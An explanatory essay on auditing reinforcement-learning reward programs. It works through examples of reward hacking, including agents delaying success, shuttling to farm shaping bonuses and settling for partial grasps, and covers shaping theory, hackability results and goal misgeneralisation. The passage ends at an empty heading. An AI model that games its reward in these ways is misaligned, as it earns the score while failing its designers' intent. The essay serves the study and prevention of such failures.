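# Can humans audit an AI agent's objective by reading its reward code?

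## What a reward program is and what it means to audit one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more of it. Researchers use the method to train simulated robots, driving systems and game players, and more recently language models. Training favours whatever behaviour earns reward, so the reward has to represent the designer's goal, and a badly chosen reward trains the wrong behaviour.

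Some rewards come from a learned reward model, a neural network fitted to human judgements or demonstrations. Others come from a reward program, which is executable code that takes a state of the environment, an action and the state that follows, and returns a number. People have long written such programs by hand, and language models now write them too. Many are about a dozen lines long, so a person can read them before any agent trains on them. Comparing the program with the designer's intent at that stage is an audit before training. Several research groups consider the possibility of such an audit an advantage of code.

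### States, actions and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) write as a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ) in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. S is the set of states. For a robot arm at a table, a state lists quantities such as the joint angles and the positions of the gripper and the block, each of which is called a state variable. A is the set of actions, here the motor commands. P, the transition dynamics, gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. R is the reward function, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1.

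The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and one complete attempt at the task is an episode. The agent's objective is to maximise the expected return, the discounted sum of the rewards along a trajectory:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The sum runs to the last step of the episode. A reward 20 steps away counts for about 36% of its value when γ = 0.95 and about 4% when γ = 0.85. An optimal policy is one that has the highest expected return in a given environment.

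The designer usually judges the result by a task metric separate from the reward, such as the share of attempts in which the robot lifts the block. In *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025), a method in which a language model writes reward code, the agent trains on a reward R, and a fitness function F scores the resulting behaviour.

The standard reason not to train on the task metric directly, given in *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), is that rewards for completing a task are sparse and delayed. A robot arm that starts by moving at random will almost never lift a block, so it receives a long run of zeros and has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add shaping terms, which are smaller rewards for getting closer to the goal. These terms make up most of the text of a typical reward program and cause most of the difficulty in reading it.

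### A program for lifting a block

The program below is a condensed version of an expert-written reward that Xie and colleagues print in full. The reward is for Lift Cube, a task in the robot simulator ManiSkill2 whose instruction is to pick up a cube and lift it by 0.2 metres.

```python
def reward(state, action, after):
    height = after.block_z - HALF_SIDE
    if height >= 0.20 and after.joint_speed <= 0.2:
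        return 2.25
    distance = norm(after.gripper_pos - after.block_pos)
    r = 1 - tanh(5 * distance)
    if after.grasped:
        r = r + 0.25
        r = r + min(height / 0.20, 1.0)
    return r
```

The first line lists the three inputs, though the calculation uses only `after`, the state that follows the action. The next line subtracts half the block's side from the height of its centre, which gives the gap between the block and the table. The `if` line tests for success, which requires that the gap be at least 20 cm and that the arm's fastest joint be nearly still. When both conditions hold, the program returns the success bonus of 2.25 and skips the remaining lines.

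Otherwise, the program calculates the distance term from the straight-line distance between the gripper and the block. It uses the function tanh, which flattens large values. The term equals 1 when the gripper is centred on the block, about 0.54 at 10 cm and about 0.10 at 30 cm. If the gripper is holding the block, the program adds a grasp bonus of 0.25 and a height term, which is the fraction of the 20 cm that the block has risen, capped at 1. The last line returns the total. The distance, grasp and height terms are shaping, and only the two lines with the success test express the task itself.

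### The claim that readable code is checkable code

Xie and colleagues say they work with reward code "given its interpretability". Hazra and colleagues go further, calling their rewards more suitable than learned reward models for safety-critical uses such as autonomous driving, because the rewards are executable Python. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) infer reward code from expert demonstrations in *GRACE* and describe that code as "inherently interpretable and verifiable".

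Reward code is at least legible to start with, whereas a learned reward model is a neural network that has to be interpreted. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, applied interpretability tools to such networks and found that the networks often implement surprising algorithms that rely on incidental features of the environment. The tools also often picked out irrelevant changes in the reward. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, wanted people to validate a learned reward before deployment, but had to convert it into a simpler equivalent before people could understand much of it.

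Legibility alone is not enough to support the claim, though. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) defines a reward's interpretability as how easily humans can understand and diagnose it, and warns that simple rewards are easier to follow but may give the agent too little feedback to learn efficiently. The shaping terms that make the block program trainable also complicate it.

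The people in these experiments made little use of the code. The person giving feedback in *Text2Reward* saw a learning curve and a video of the trained robot, but no code. The evaluators in *REvolve* compared video clips of 30 to 40 seconds.

Xie and colleagues read the programs after training to explain why some had worked better than others. One machine-written reward, for opening a cabinet door, lacked a term for the door's change of position, and they blame that omission for slow learning. It also lacked a final stage for steadying the door, and they credit that omission with making the task easier to learn than under the expert's reward. Both explanations may well be right. But someone reading the program before training would have had to predict which omission would slow learning and which would help, and that is much harder than explaining a known result.

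### Four questions

"Auditable" covers at least four different things that a reader might be able to establish:

1. Can a reader tell what the code computes?
2. Can the reader tell which behaviour maximises it?
3. Does that behaviour match the intent?
4. Will the trained agent pursue it?

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) makes a similar distinction between training records and trained policies: a perfect result on an integrity check "certifies the artifact; it does not certify the policy". The block program shows that the answers can differ widely even for ten lines of code.

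The code's calculations are mostly clear. Anyone who knows some Python can work out the reward for any state by hand and catch oddities in the process. For instance, the success test checks height and stillness but not whether the gripper is holding the block, so a block resting on the robot's forearm at 20 cm would count as lifted. The expert original has the same gap, which a reader can find without a training run.

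The only unclear name is `grasped`. In the original, it is a call to a simulator function with a maximum angle of 30 degrees, and a reader has to open that function to learn what counts as a grasp. Longer programs have more such names. *FOCUS* (2026) prints a reward for the same kind of task with at least six weighted terms, including reaching (weight 10), grasping (8) and lifting (15), each of which refers to a separate function.

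Which behaviour maximises the reward is another matter. Suppose the gripper already has the block just under the line, and compare two ways of going on. The arm could raise the block to 20 cm and stop, which earns 2.25. Or it could hold the block at 19 cm, which with the gripper centred earns 1 + 0.25 + 0.95 = 2.20 at every step. The returns from that moment on, for a long episode, are these:

| Does success end the episode? | γ | Lift to 20 cm and stop | Hold at 19 cm |
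|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.95 | 2.25 | 44 |
| Yes | 0.85 | 2.25 | 14.7 |
| No | 0.95 | 45 | 44 |
| No | 0.85 | 15 | 14.7 |

If the episode continues after success, the arm earns the most reward by lifting the block and holding it up. If success ends the episode, finishing forfeits all later reward, so the best policy delays success as long as possible. The ten lines of code are the same in both cases and do not include the rule for when an episode ends, so a reader who understands every line still cannot tell which behaviour earns the most reward.

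The awkward case is realistic. Sun and colleagues observe that many environments end the episode when the agent completes the task, so a long failed attempt can collect more reward than a short successful one. When they test a reward against recorded attempts, they compare average reward per step to cancel the effect of length. This makes the comparison fairer, but the agent still maximises the sum, so it has an incentive to delay finishing the task.

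Judging whether the best behaviour matches the intent requires knowing both. A reward is misspecified if its optimal policy differs from what the designer intended. The block program is misspecified if the episode ends at success, but roughly right if the episode continues. An exploit, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, is behaviour that earns high reward while failing the intent. Holding the block at 19 cm for the whole episode would be an exploit.

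A policy can exploit a reward without being optimal under it. *Learning Reward for Physical Skills using Large Language Model* (2023) prints a machine-written grasp-and-lift reward that gives 5 points per step for touching the object and 2 points per metre of height. Raising the object to 20 cm adds 0.38 points. The best policy under that reward still lifts the object, but an arm that merely rests against it gets more than 90% of the points. The task reward printed beside it gives that arm no points while the object stays on the floor.

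Intent is often vaguer than the code meant to express it. The Lift Cube instruction specifies 20 cm, but in SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation*, a tutorial for another simulator, a cube counts as lifted at 2 cm. Xie and colleagues asked for a reward that would make a simulated four-legged robot lie down, but the instruction did not mention orientation, and the robot lay the wrong way up. A user noticed this when watching the result and asked for the torso to face the other way. A careful reader of the code might have noticed earlier, but only if they had thought to ask about orientation.

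Finally, even when the optimum is fine, the trained agent may not pursue it, because training is a search that can stop short. Sapora and colleagues report that in a task of opening two doors, an agent trained on a correct reward without shaping was stuck in a poor routine until they had the language model add shaping terms. In the block program with an episode that runs on, holding at 19 cm earns about 98% of the best possible return, so an agent that settles there has little to gain by moving.

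A training log printed by Sun and colleagues shows that it can be hard to tell whether a reward program's optimum is bad or training failed to find it. Their language model's first reward program for Lift Cube gave 0.5 per step for grasping the cube and 1.0 for having it at the goal height, with small penalties for distance and large movements. In an evaluation after 192,000 training steps, the agent's success rate was 0%. It collected an average of 77 out of a possible 100 points of grasp reward per episode, but no lifting reward.

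The language model suggested that the agent might have come to prefer grasping without lifting. This is possible if success ended the episode, because a successful lift was then worth about 1.5 once, while holding on was worth up to 10 at γ = 0.95. But the reward also stayed flat between the table and the goal height, so the agent may never have discovered the extra point. The code is perfectly readable, but both it and the log are consistent with either explanation.

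For this last question, some practitioners audit the agent's behaviour instead of its reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends logging every trajectory in full and auditing the behaviour, because the score goes up when an agent games it. This is sensible advice, but such an audit happens during or after training, and readable reward code was appealing because it might allow an audit before training.

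### What an auditor needs besides the code

To get from what the block program computes to what it rewards most, an auditor needs four further pieces of information.

The environment's dynamics matter even when the episode continues after success. Raising the block the last centimetre adds 0.05 to the reward per step. If that movement carried more than about a 2% chance of losing the block for good, holding at 19 cm would again earn more on average. The chance of a slip depends on friction, which ManiSkill2 varies between episodes along with the starting positions. The dynamics also determine whether the block could ever come to rest on the forearm, and so whether the missing grasp check matters in practice.

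The termination rules determine whether the upper or lower half of the table above applies. An auditor needs to know what ends an episode, including whether success does, and the maximum number of steps the agent gets.

The discount factor is usually set with the other training settings. Xie and colleagues list it among the hyperparameters, at 0.95 for one learning algorithm on ManiSkill2 and 0.85 for another. This difference can determine whether the same reward program, in the same environment, is sound or misspecified. Suppose a designer notices the problem with ending episodes at success and raises the bonus from 2.25 to 20. At γ = 0.85 the repair works, because holding at 19 cm is worth only 14.7. At γ = 0.95 holding is worth 44, so the agent still does better by never finishing.

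It matters where each state variable comes from because the reward program does not check its inputs. In a simulator, the inputs are exact. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube* reads the cube's true position from the physics engine and gets the grasp signal from a separate function. Xie and colleagues consider it a convenience that reward code does not have to handle perception. Hazra and colleagues state that their method assumes the observation variables are known, and suggest that in real driving these could come from sensors or vision models.

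On a physical robot, `block_z` has to be estimated. When Xie and colleagues moved their trained policies to a real arm, they estimated the cube's position from an incomplete outline produced by a depth camera and an image-segmentation model. If a reward program had used those estimates, a one-centimetre error would have been enough for it to count a block held at 19 cm as a success.

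## What theory says can be read off a reward program

The best behaviour under the block program depended on the rule for ending episodes and the discount factor, neither of which was in the code. A smaller program shows the same dependence, and its optimal policy takes one line of algebra to find.

### One program, several optimal policies

An agent moves around a grid, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal. The designer has marked the square next to the goal as a checkpoint to help the agent find its way.

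```python
def reward(state, action, after):
    if after.at_goal:
        return 1.0
    if after.at_checkpoint and not state.at_checkpoint:
        return 0.1
    return 0.0
```

Suppose the agent is standing on the checkpoint. Stepping to the goal earns 1 immediately. Stepping away and back again earns nothing on the first step and 0.1 on the second, and the agent can repeat the trip for as long as the episode lasts. With no step limit, the return from shuttling forever is

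0.1γ + 0.1γ³ + 0.1γ⁵ + … = 0.1γ / (1 − γ²)

At γ = 0.99 this comes to about 4.97, nearly five times the value of the goal. Shuttling for a while and then finishing earns something in between, so the optimal policy never finishes. Shuttling forever and going straight to the goal are equally good when 0.1γ = 1 − γ², near γ = 0.951. Below that value, the agent does best by going straight to the goal. This threshold does not appear in the reward code, and working it out requires knowing that a round trip takes two steps.

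Changing the environment changes the answer just as easily. In every row of this table, finishing is worth 1 and the six lines of code are the same.

| Environment | γ | Return from shuttling forever | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip takes 2 steps | 0.99 | 4.97 | Shuttle |
| Round trip takes 2 steps | 0.95 | 0.97 | Finish |
| Round trip takes 10 steps | 0.99 | 0.96 | Finish |
| 2 steps, with a 10% risk per trip of a fall that ends the episode before the bonus | 0.99 | 0.76 | Finish |
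| A one-way door prevents any return to the checkpoint | 0.99 | 0 | Finish |

With a step limit and γ = 0.99, an agent that can tell how much time is left does best by shuttling until the last moment and then stepping to the goal. A task metric that only counts arrivals would record this as a success.

Raising the goal's value is as unreliable here as raising the success bonus was for the block program. A goal worth 5 is just enough to outweigh shuttling at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 0.999 shuttling is worth about 50.

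### Shaping terms that leave the optimum alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, traced bugs of this kind to the form of the bonus and found a form that avoids them. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on that paper, illustrates the bug with a bicycle that loses 1 point per step, earns 100 at the goal and gets a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back earn a net 1 point, so without discounting the bicycle can collect unlimited reward by moving back and forth forever and never reaching the goal. The slides also cite a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle rode in circles.

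The solution is to charge for leaving as well as pay for arriving. The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the bicycle, Klassen uses potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road. With no discounting, a step forward still earns the bonus of 3, but a step back now loses 3, so a round trip gains nothing from shaping and loses 2 points to step penalties.

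Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out what happens over a whole episode. Discounting each shaping reward and adding them up gives, for an episode of n steps,

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle of the sum appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last terms remain. The agent can't control the first, Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode starts. If the last term is zero, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, and the policies stay in the same order. In an endless task with γ below 1, the last term shrinks to zero. This is why adding a potential-based term leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved.

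The repaired checkpoint program looks like this, with `GAMMA` standing for the discount factor used in training:

```python
def potential(s):
    if s.episode_over:
        return 0.0
    return 0.1 if s.at_checkpoint else 0.0

def reward(state, action, after):
    task = 1.0 if after.at_goal else 0.0
    return task + GAMMA * potential(after) - potential(state)
```

At γ = 0.99, stepping onto the checkpoint gives a reward of 0.099 and stepping off gives a reward of −0.1. From the checkpoint, shuttling forever now has a return of −0.1 and finishing has a return of 0.9. The gap is exactly 1, the same as with no checkpoint bonus, and it stays 1 for every discount factor and round-trip length.

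The same rewrite would fix the block program from the previous section. If its distance, grasp and height terms were rewritten as a potential, holding the block at 19 cm forever would have a return of −2.20. When success ends the episode, finishing would have a return of 2.25 − 2.20 = 0.05. That is 2.25 more than holding the block, which is the full value of the success bonus.

Grześ shows why the potential has to be zero when an episode ends. His example is a task with two terminal states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should prefer the second, but the shaped rewards for entering them are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so it prefers the first for any γ above about 0.1. Setting both terminal potentials to zero removes the error. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*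 (2025) points out that the rule also covers episodes that run out of time. A designer could easily miss that case because the state at the time limit may look ordinary.

The discount factor in the formula also has to match the one in training. Suppose the checkpoint has a potential of 2, the agent can stand still, and the designer leaves out γ, so the shaping reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Standing on the checkpoint then gives a reward of 0, while finishing gives 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent stays put. With γ restored at 0.99, standing still gives −0.02 per step, for a discounted total of −2, and finishing at −1 is better again.

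### Why an auditor can check this from the text

To confirm that a shaping term is harmless in this sense, an auditor checks that it is a difference of one function applied to two successive states, that the function reads only the state, that the multiplier equals the training discount, and that the function returns zero whenever an episode ends. Only the last two checks require information from outside the reward program, and the auditor can get it by looking up a setting or a rule. The auditor does not need to know about friction, the length of round trips or the chance of a fall, because the shaping terms cancel along every possible trajectory.

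The auditor does not need to understand the potential. Φ could be a hundred lines of geometry with badly named variables, and the sum would still telescope. Once the auditor has confirmed the form of the shaping terms, they can compare only the remaining terms with the intent. For the repaired checkpoint program, that leaves one line. I think this is the best case for auditing reward code before training, although the check covers only the effect of the shaping terms, not whether the task reward is right.

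Checking that the shaping has the potential-based form is also safer than judging each bonus separately. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) describes a navigation task whose potential is minus the scaled distance to the goal. Falling into lava ends the episode and raises the potential to zero, which gives the agent a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earns 0.5, while the best step forward earns at most 0.12. Someone reading the code line by line would probably report this as a bug. But episodes collect the same discounted total of shaping whether they end in lava or at the goal, so the optimal policy depends only on the task reward. An agent early in training may still favor the lava because it hasn't yet learned what happens later.

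*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a potential-based term can give positive rewards on individual steps around a loop. The guarantee is only that no loop becomes advantageous relative to the original objective. This corrects a related misreading, sometimes repeated, that such a term gives no reward around a loop.

The theorem's converse makes the check more valuable. Ng, Harada and Russell found that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all of it by a positive factor, may produce worse policies unless the designer assumes something about the environment. A shaping term that fails the check may still be fine in a particular environment, but the auditor has to do the kind of calculation in the checkpoint table to find out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result to all transformations that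 preserve optimal policies for a given task, but an auditor has to know the task to use this larger set.

Later work has loosened the form, making it somewhat harder to read. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reviews these extensions, one of which allows potentials that change over time. It also describes a method for converting any reward into a potential-based one, and a later demonstration that the conversion can alter the optimal policy. The researchers who showed this proposed shrinking the shaping rewards as training proceeds instead, so that the guarantee holds by the end. An auditor would then need to read the training schedule along with the reward.

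Language models do not write rewards in the safe form unless someone asks for it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) states that its machine-written rewards carry no guarantee because they lack the discount correction and may include extra terms, such as penalties for standing still. It adds that a bonus given once per milestone cannot accumulate but can still change which trajectory scores highest, while a bonus given at every step can favour delay.

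### Simplified rewards and hackable pairs

So far we have assumed the task reward is correct. In practice, a short program usually leaves out some of what the designer cares about, and the auditor wants to know whether the omissions are safe.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a precise test for this. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under the proxy, the reward used in training. The pair of rewards is hackable, in a given environment and for a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

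J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. If no such switch exists, the pair is unhackable, and training on the proxy can never lower the true return.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the latter. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. If the rooms are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that rewards them all equally is also unhackable. But if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores cleaning the two less valuable rooms above cleaning only the kitchen,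 even though the kitchen is worth more to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues say, roughly, that leaving details out of a reward function is harmless as long as all the omitted details together matter less than any single detail that remains. An auditor cannot apply this rule from the program alone, because the program does not contain the omitted details.

The safe cases can also become hackable if the robot is allowed to randomize its actions. One example is the proxy that omits the kitchen. Policy X always cleans only the attic, so it scores 1 under both rewards. Policy Y always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, so it scores 1.5 under the true reward and 0.5 under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable because the proxy ranks X above Y, the reverse of the true reward's ranking.

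The main theorem generalises this. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, and a reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same return. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that depend only on the current state, including random ones, any unhackable pair of non-trivial rewards must be equivalent. Their proof relies on expected return being linear in the discounted number of visits to each state and action, since it is the sum of those visits times their rewards. Small changes in a random policy can shift the visits in any feasible direction. If two non-trivial rewards rank any policies differently, some direction raises one return and lowers the other.

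The theorem still applies if we consider only policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy return, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

The result is more encouraging for finite sets of policies, such as all deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward in this setting forms an unhackable pair with some non-trivial, non-equivalent reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identifies a gap in this proof, which also requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. If they do, any two non-trivial rewards rank the policies in either the same order or opposite orders. The condition fails only in degenerate cases, so the broader conclusion still holds.

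Even if a reward has a safe partner, the simplification a designer has in mind may not be one. A toy environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies, which can be ranked in 24 ways. Skalse and colleagues found that rewards can produce only 12 of these rankings. For one of the 12, a simpler reward can tie the two worst policies, but no non-trivial reward can tie the middle two and keep the rest in order.

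I think this should worry an auditor less than the theorem first suggests. The original checkpoint program at γ = 0.9 has the right optimal policy, since shuttling has a return of only 0.47. But the program is still hackable relative to the plain goal reward. An agent that waits 20 steps on the checkpoint and then finishes has a return of 0.12 under both rewards, so the program ranks endless shuttling above late arrival. This matters if training stops at shuttling instead of continuing to the optimal policy.

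Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts behaviours that score badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, even if no agent would ever find them, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. They also stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. The theorem still means that no auditor can certify a simplified reward as safe against every change of policy, however short and clear the code is.

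A weaker definition from 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, is closer to what an auditor wants to know. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable if the policy that is optimal for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Only these two policies are compared, so how the proxy ranks late arrival against shuttling no longer matters. But to apply this test, an auditor needs the optimal policy, the reference policy and the true reward, and the program contains none of them.

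Working out the optimal policy in a simulator, or in one's head, can also mislead an auditor. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same style of definition to models of the environment's dynamics, calling two models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders under the same reward. For large sets of policies, this is essentially unavoidable unless the models agree on the whole ranking or one is trivial, and here a safe pair of models is not guaranteed to exist even for finite sets. So an auditor with a perfect reward and a slightly wrong simulator can still misjudge which behaviour is better. But the paper derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed version of the problem cannot arise.

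### Measuring the distance between two rewards

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a measure of how far apart two reward functions are, rather than whether they ever disagree. The measure, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), does not require training an agent.

Researchers usually evaluate a learned reward model by training a policy on it and watching how the policy behaves. This method can't distinguish a bad reward from a failed training run. It can also miss a bad reward. If a user ranks three outcomes A, B, C and the reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent goes to A under either ranking, and the error appears only when A becomes unreachable and the agent picks C over B.

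EPIC first removes potential-based shaping. It replaces each reward R with a canonical version,

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn at random from distributions the user chooses, and E is the average over those draws. If someone adds a potential to R, the extra terms cancel, so all shaped versions of a reward have the same canonical form. The second step draws transitions from a "coverage distribution" and calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive rescaling, and 1 for exact opposites.

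EPIC is therefore a numerical version of the textual check on shaping terms. For the checkpoint task, it can compare each program with the plain goal reward over three states: the checkpoint, the square beside it and the goal. With γ = 0.99, every transition weighted equally and no reward after the goal, the original program's distance from the plain goal reward is about 0.045, and the repaired program's is 0.

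Under the two-step shuttle, the agent never reaches the goal, even though the EPIC distance between the two rewards is only 0.045. If a one-way door prevented the shuttle, the optimal policies under both rewards would agree, and the distance would still be 0.045. EPIC excludes the environment's dynamics by design so that its results carry over to new environments, but this also means it cannot identify the environments in which a small difference matters.

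Gleave and colleagues do prove an upper bound on the damage. The true return lost by optimising the wrong reward is at most

16K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K measures how badly the coverage distribution under-represents the transitions that the optimal policies make. The bound shrinks to zero as D does, in any environment that the coverage distribution represents well enough. For the three-state checkpoint task with two actions, however, it comes to several hundred, when the most an agent can lose is 1. As a guarantee for an auditor it is useful only when D is extremely small. There is no matching lower bound, because in some environments all policies earn the same and the choice of reward makes no difference.

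*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's canonical form uses transitions unlike any in a learned model's training data, where the model's output is unreliable. A program at least applies the same explicit rule to every transition, so it suits EPIC better in this respect. *STARC* (2023) offers a more general framework for distances between rewards.

Any such distance requires a second reward. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. A designer who has written the task metric as code can use it as the reference, and a small distance then suggests that shaping has not changed the reward much. The comparison does not show whether the task metric captures the designer's intent. For the block program, both rewards would lack the check that the gripper is holding the block, so the omission would not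 add to the distance between them.

When there is no reference reward to compare against, Gleave and colleagues suggest clustering rewards from different methods, on the grounds that agreement makes a reward more likely to be correct. They also suggest that interpreting one member of a cluster closely could give some assurance about the rest. This could save an auditor time if several people had written programs for the same task, but it would not catch something they had all forgotten.

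### The right reward and the wrong goal

Even if the reward is correct, the shaping has the safe form and the agent trains to a high score, the agent may have learned to do something else that happened to earn the same reward during training.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode, and no reward for anything else. This reward program is very simple, and it is correct for the task of collecting the coin.

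In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The levels varied in other ways, and the agent learned to reach the end reliably. When Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random accessible locations, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue a different objective from the reward it trained on.

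The researchers tested what the agent had learned by making the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it kept moving right and passed through. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a coin's presence had no discernible effect on them. So the part that chooses actions had learned to move right instead of seeking the coin, while the critic had learned to value being near the wall.

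Unlike an exploit, this behaviour scores poorly, even though the reward program specifies exactly the right goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also distinguishes misspecifying a goal from misgeneralising it, and notes that both can happen at once. Reading the reward program would not reveal misgeneralisation, because the error is not in the program.

The relevant information is in the training environments. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with a different learning algorithm also went for the coin, but it kept learning in the test levels, without any reward information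 from them.

Changing what training optimises may also help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the usual objective, maximising average return over the training levels, with minimising worst-case regret, the largest gap in any level between the best possible return and the agent's own. If the coin is at the end in 999 levels out of 1,000, always running right lowers the average return by at most a thousandth, so approximate training can easily produce an agent that does this. Worst-case regret depends only on the level with the largest gap, so the one unusual level is not averaged away. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average return, but not when it approximately minimises worst-case regret. In its grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always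 find the policy that minimises worst-case regret.

An auditor could therefore read the code that generates training levels and look for features that always accompany the reward. In CoinRun, the coin's fixed position would be easy to spot. In a second experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of the 102 trials they counted. An auditor who read the reward code and the level generator could have noticed that training never separated colour from shape, but would have had no basis for predicting that the agent would follow colour.

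## Studies of people writing and interpreting reward functions

The calculations in the last two sections were short, but an auditor has to think of doing them. Researchers have tested whether people do by asking them to write rewards, predict behaviour from rewards, and choose between rewards that other people had written. Most of these experiments use tasks much simpler than lifting a block, so they show which mistakes people make even when the reward is easy to read.

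### Thirty practitioners and four numbers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) recruited 30 people from four US research universities who had studied or used reinforcement learning. Seventeen were PhD students, and the others ranged from advanced undergraduates to a postdoctoral researcher. Each had an hour to train an agent for a game called Hungry Thirsty.

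The game takes place on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls between some of the squares. At each of 200 steps the agent can move, eat or drink. It has a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and it is hungry again on any step that doesn't follow a meal. The task metric is the number of steps without hunger, so the agent should eat as often as it can and go back for water when it gets thirsty.

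The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. In the order [hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither], the task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. The block program hid details in the helper function `grasped`, but a reward in this format has no helper functions. Participants also chose a learning algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents, and talked through their reasoning as they worked.

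To check the final rewards, Booth and colleagues used value iteration, an algorithm that calculates a near-optimal policy directly from the rules of the environment. They ran it once with the participant's reward and discount factor and once with the reward [0, 0, 1, 1]. They then counted the steps without hunger under each policy and considered the participant's reward valid for that layout if the counts matched.

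With food and water at adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) were valid. With food and water at opposite corners, only 14 (47%) were, so more than half of these practitioners misspecified a reward made of four numbers for a task they could describe in a sentence. Only 4 of the first 12 participants, who worked on a 6×6 grid, wrote a reward that was valid with opposite corners. Booth and colleagues then shrank the grid to 4×4 because people were struggling, and 10 of the other 18 succeeded.

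Training agents did not reliably reveal these mistakes. The game drew a new layout for each agent, and in 4 of the 12 possible layouts the food and water were at opposite corners. If all layouts were equally likely, a participant who trained only the required three agents had about a 30% chance of seeing none of these four.

The transcripts suggest a cause. In 83% of sessions, the participant set the numbers by ranking the four states from worst to best. Participant P25, for example, reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that being both was worst, and that avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger. The resulting reward, [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], ranks the states sensibly, but its optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards add up over time or how often the agent would visit each state.

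An auditor reading reward code could make the same mistake. Someone who treats each number as a grade for its state would agree with the grades in P25's reward and approve it.

### One participant's reward, step by step

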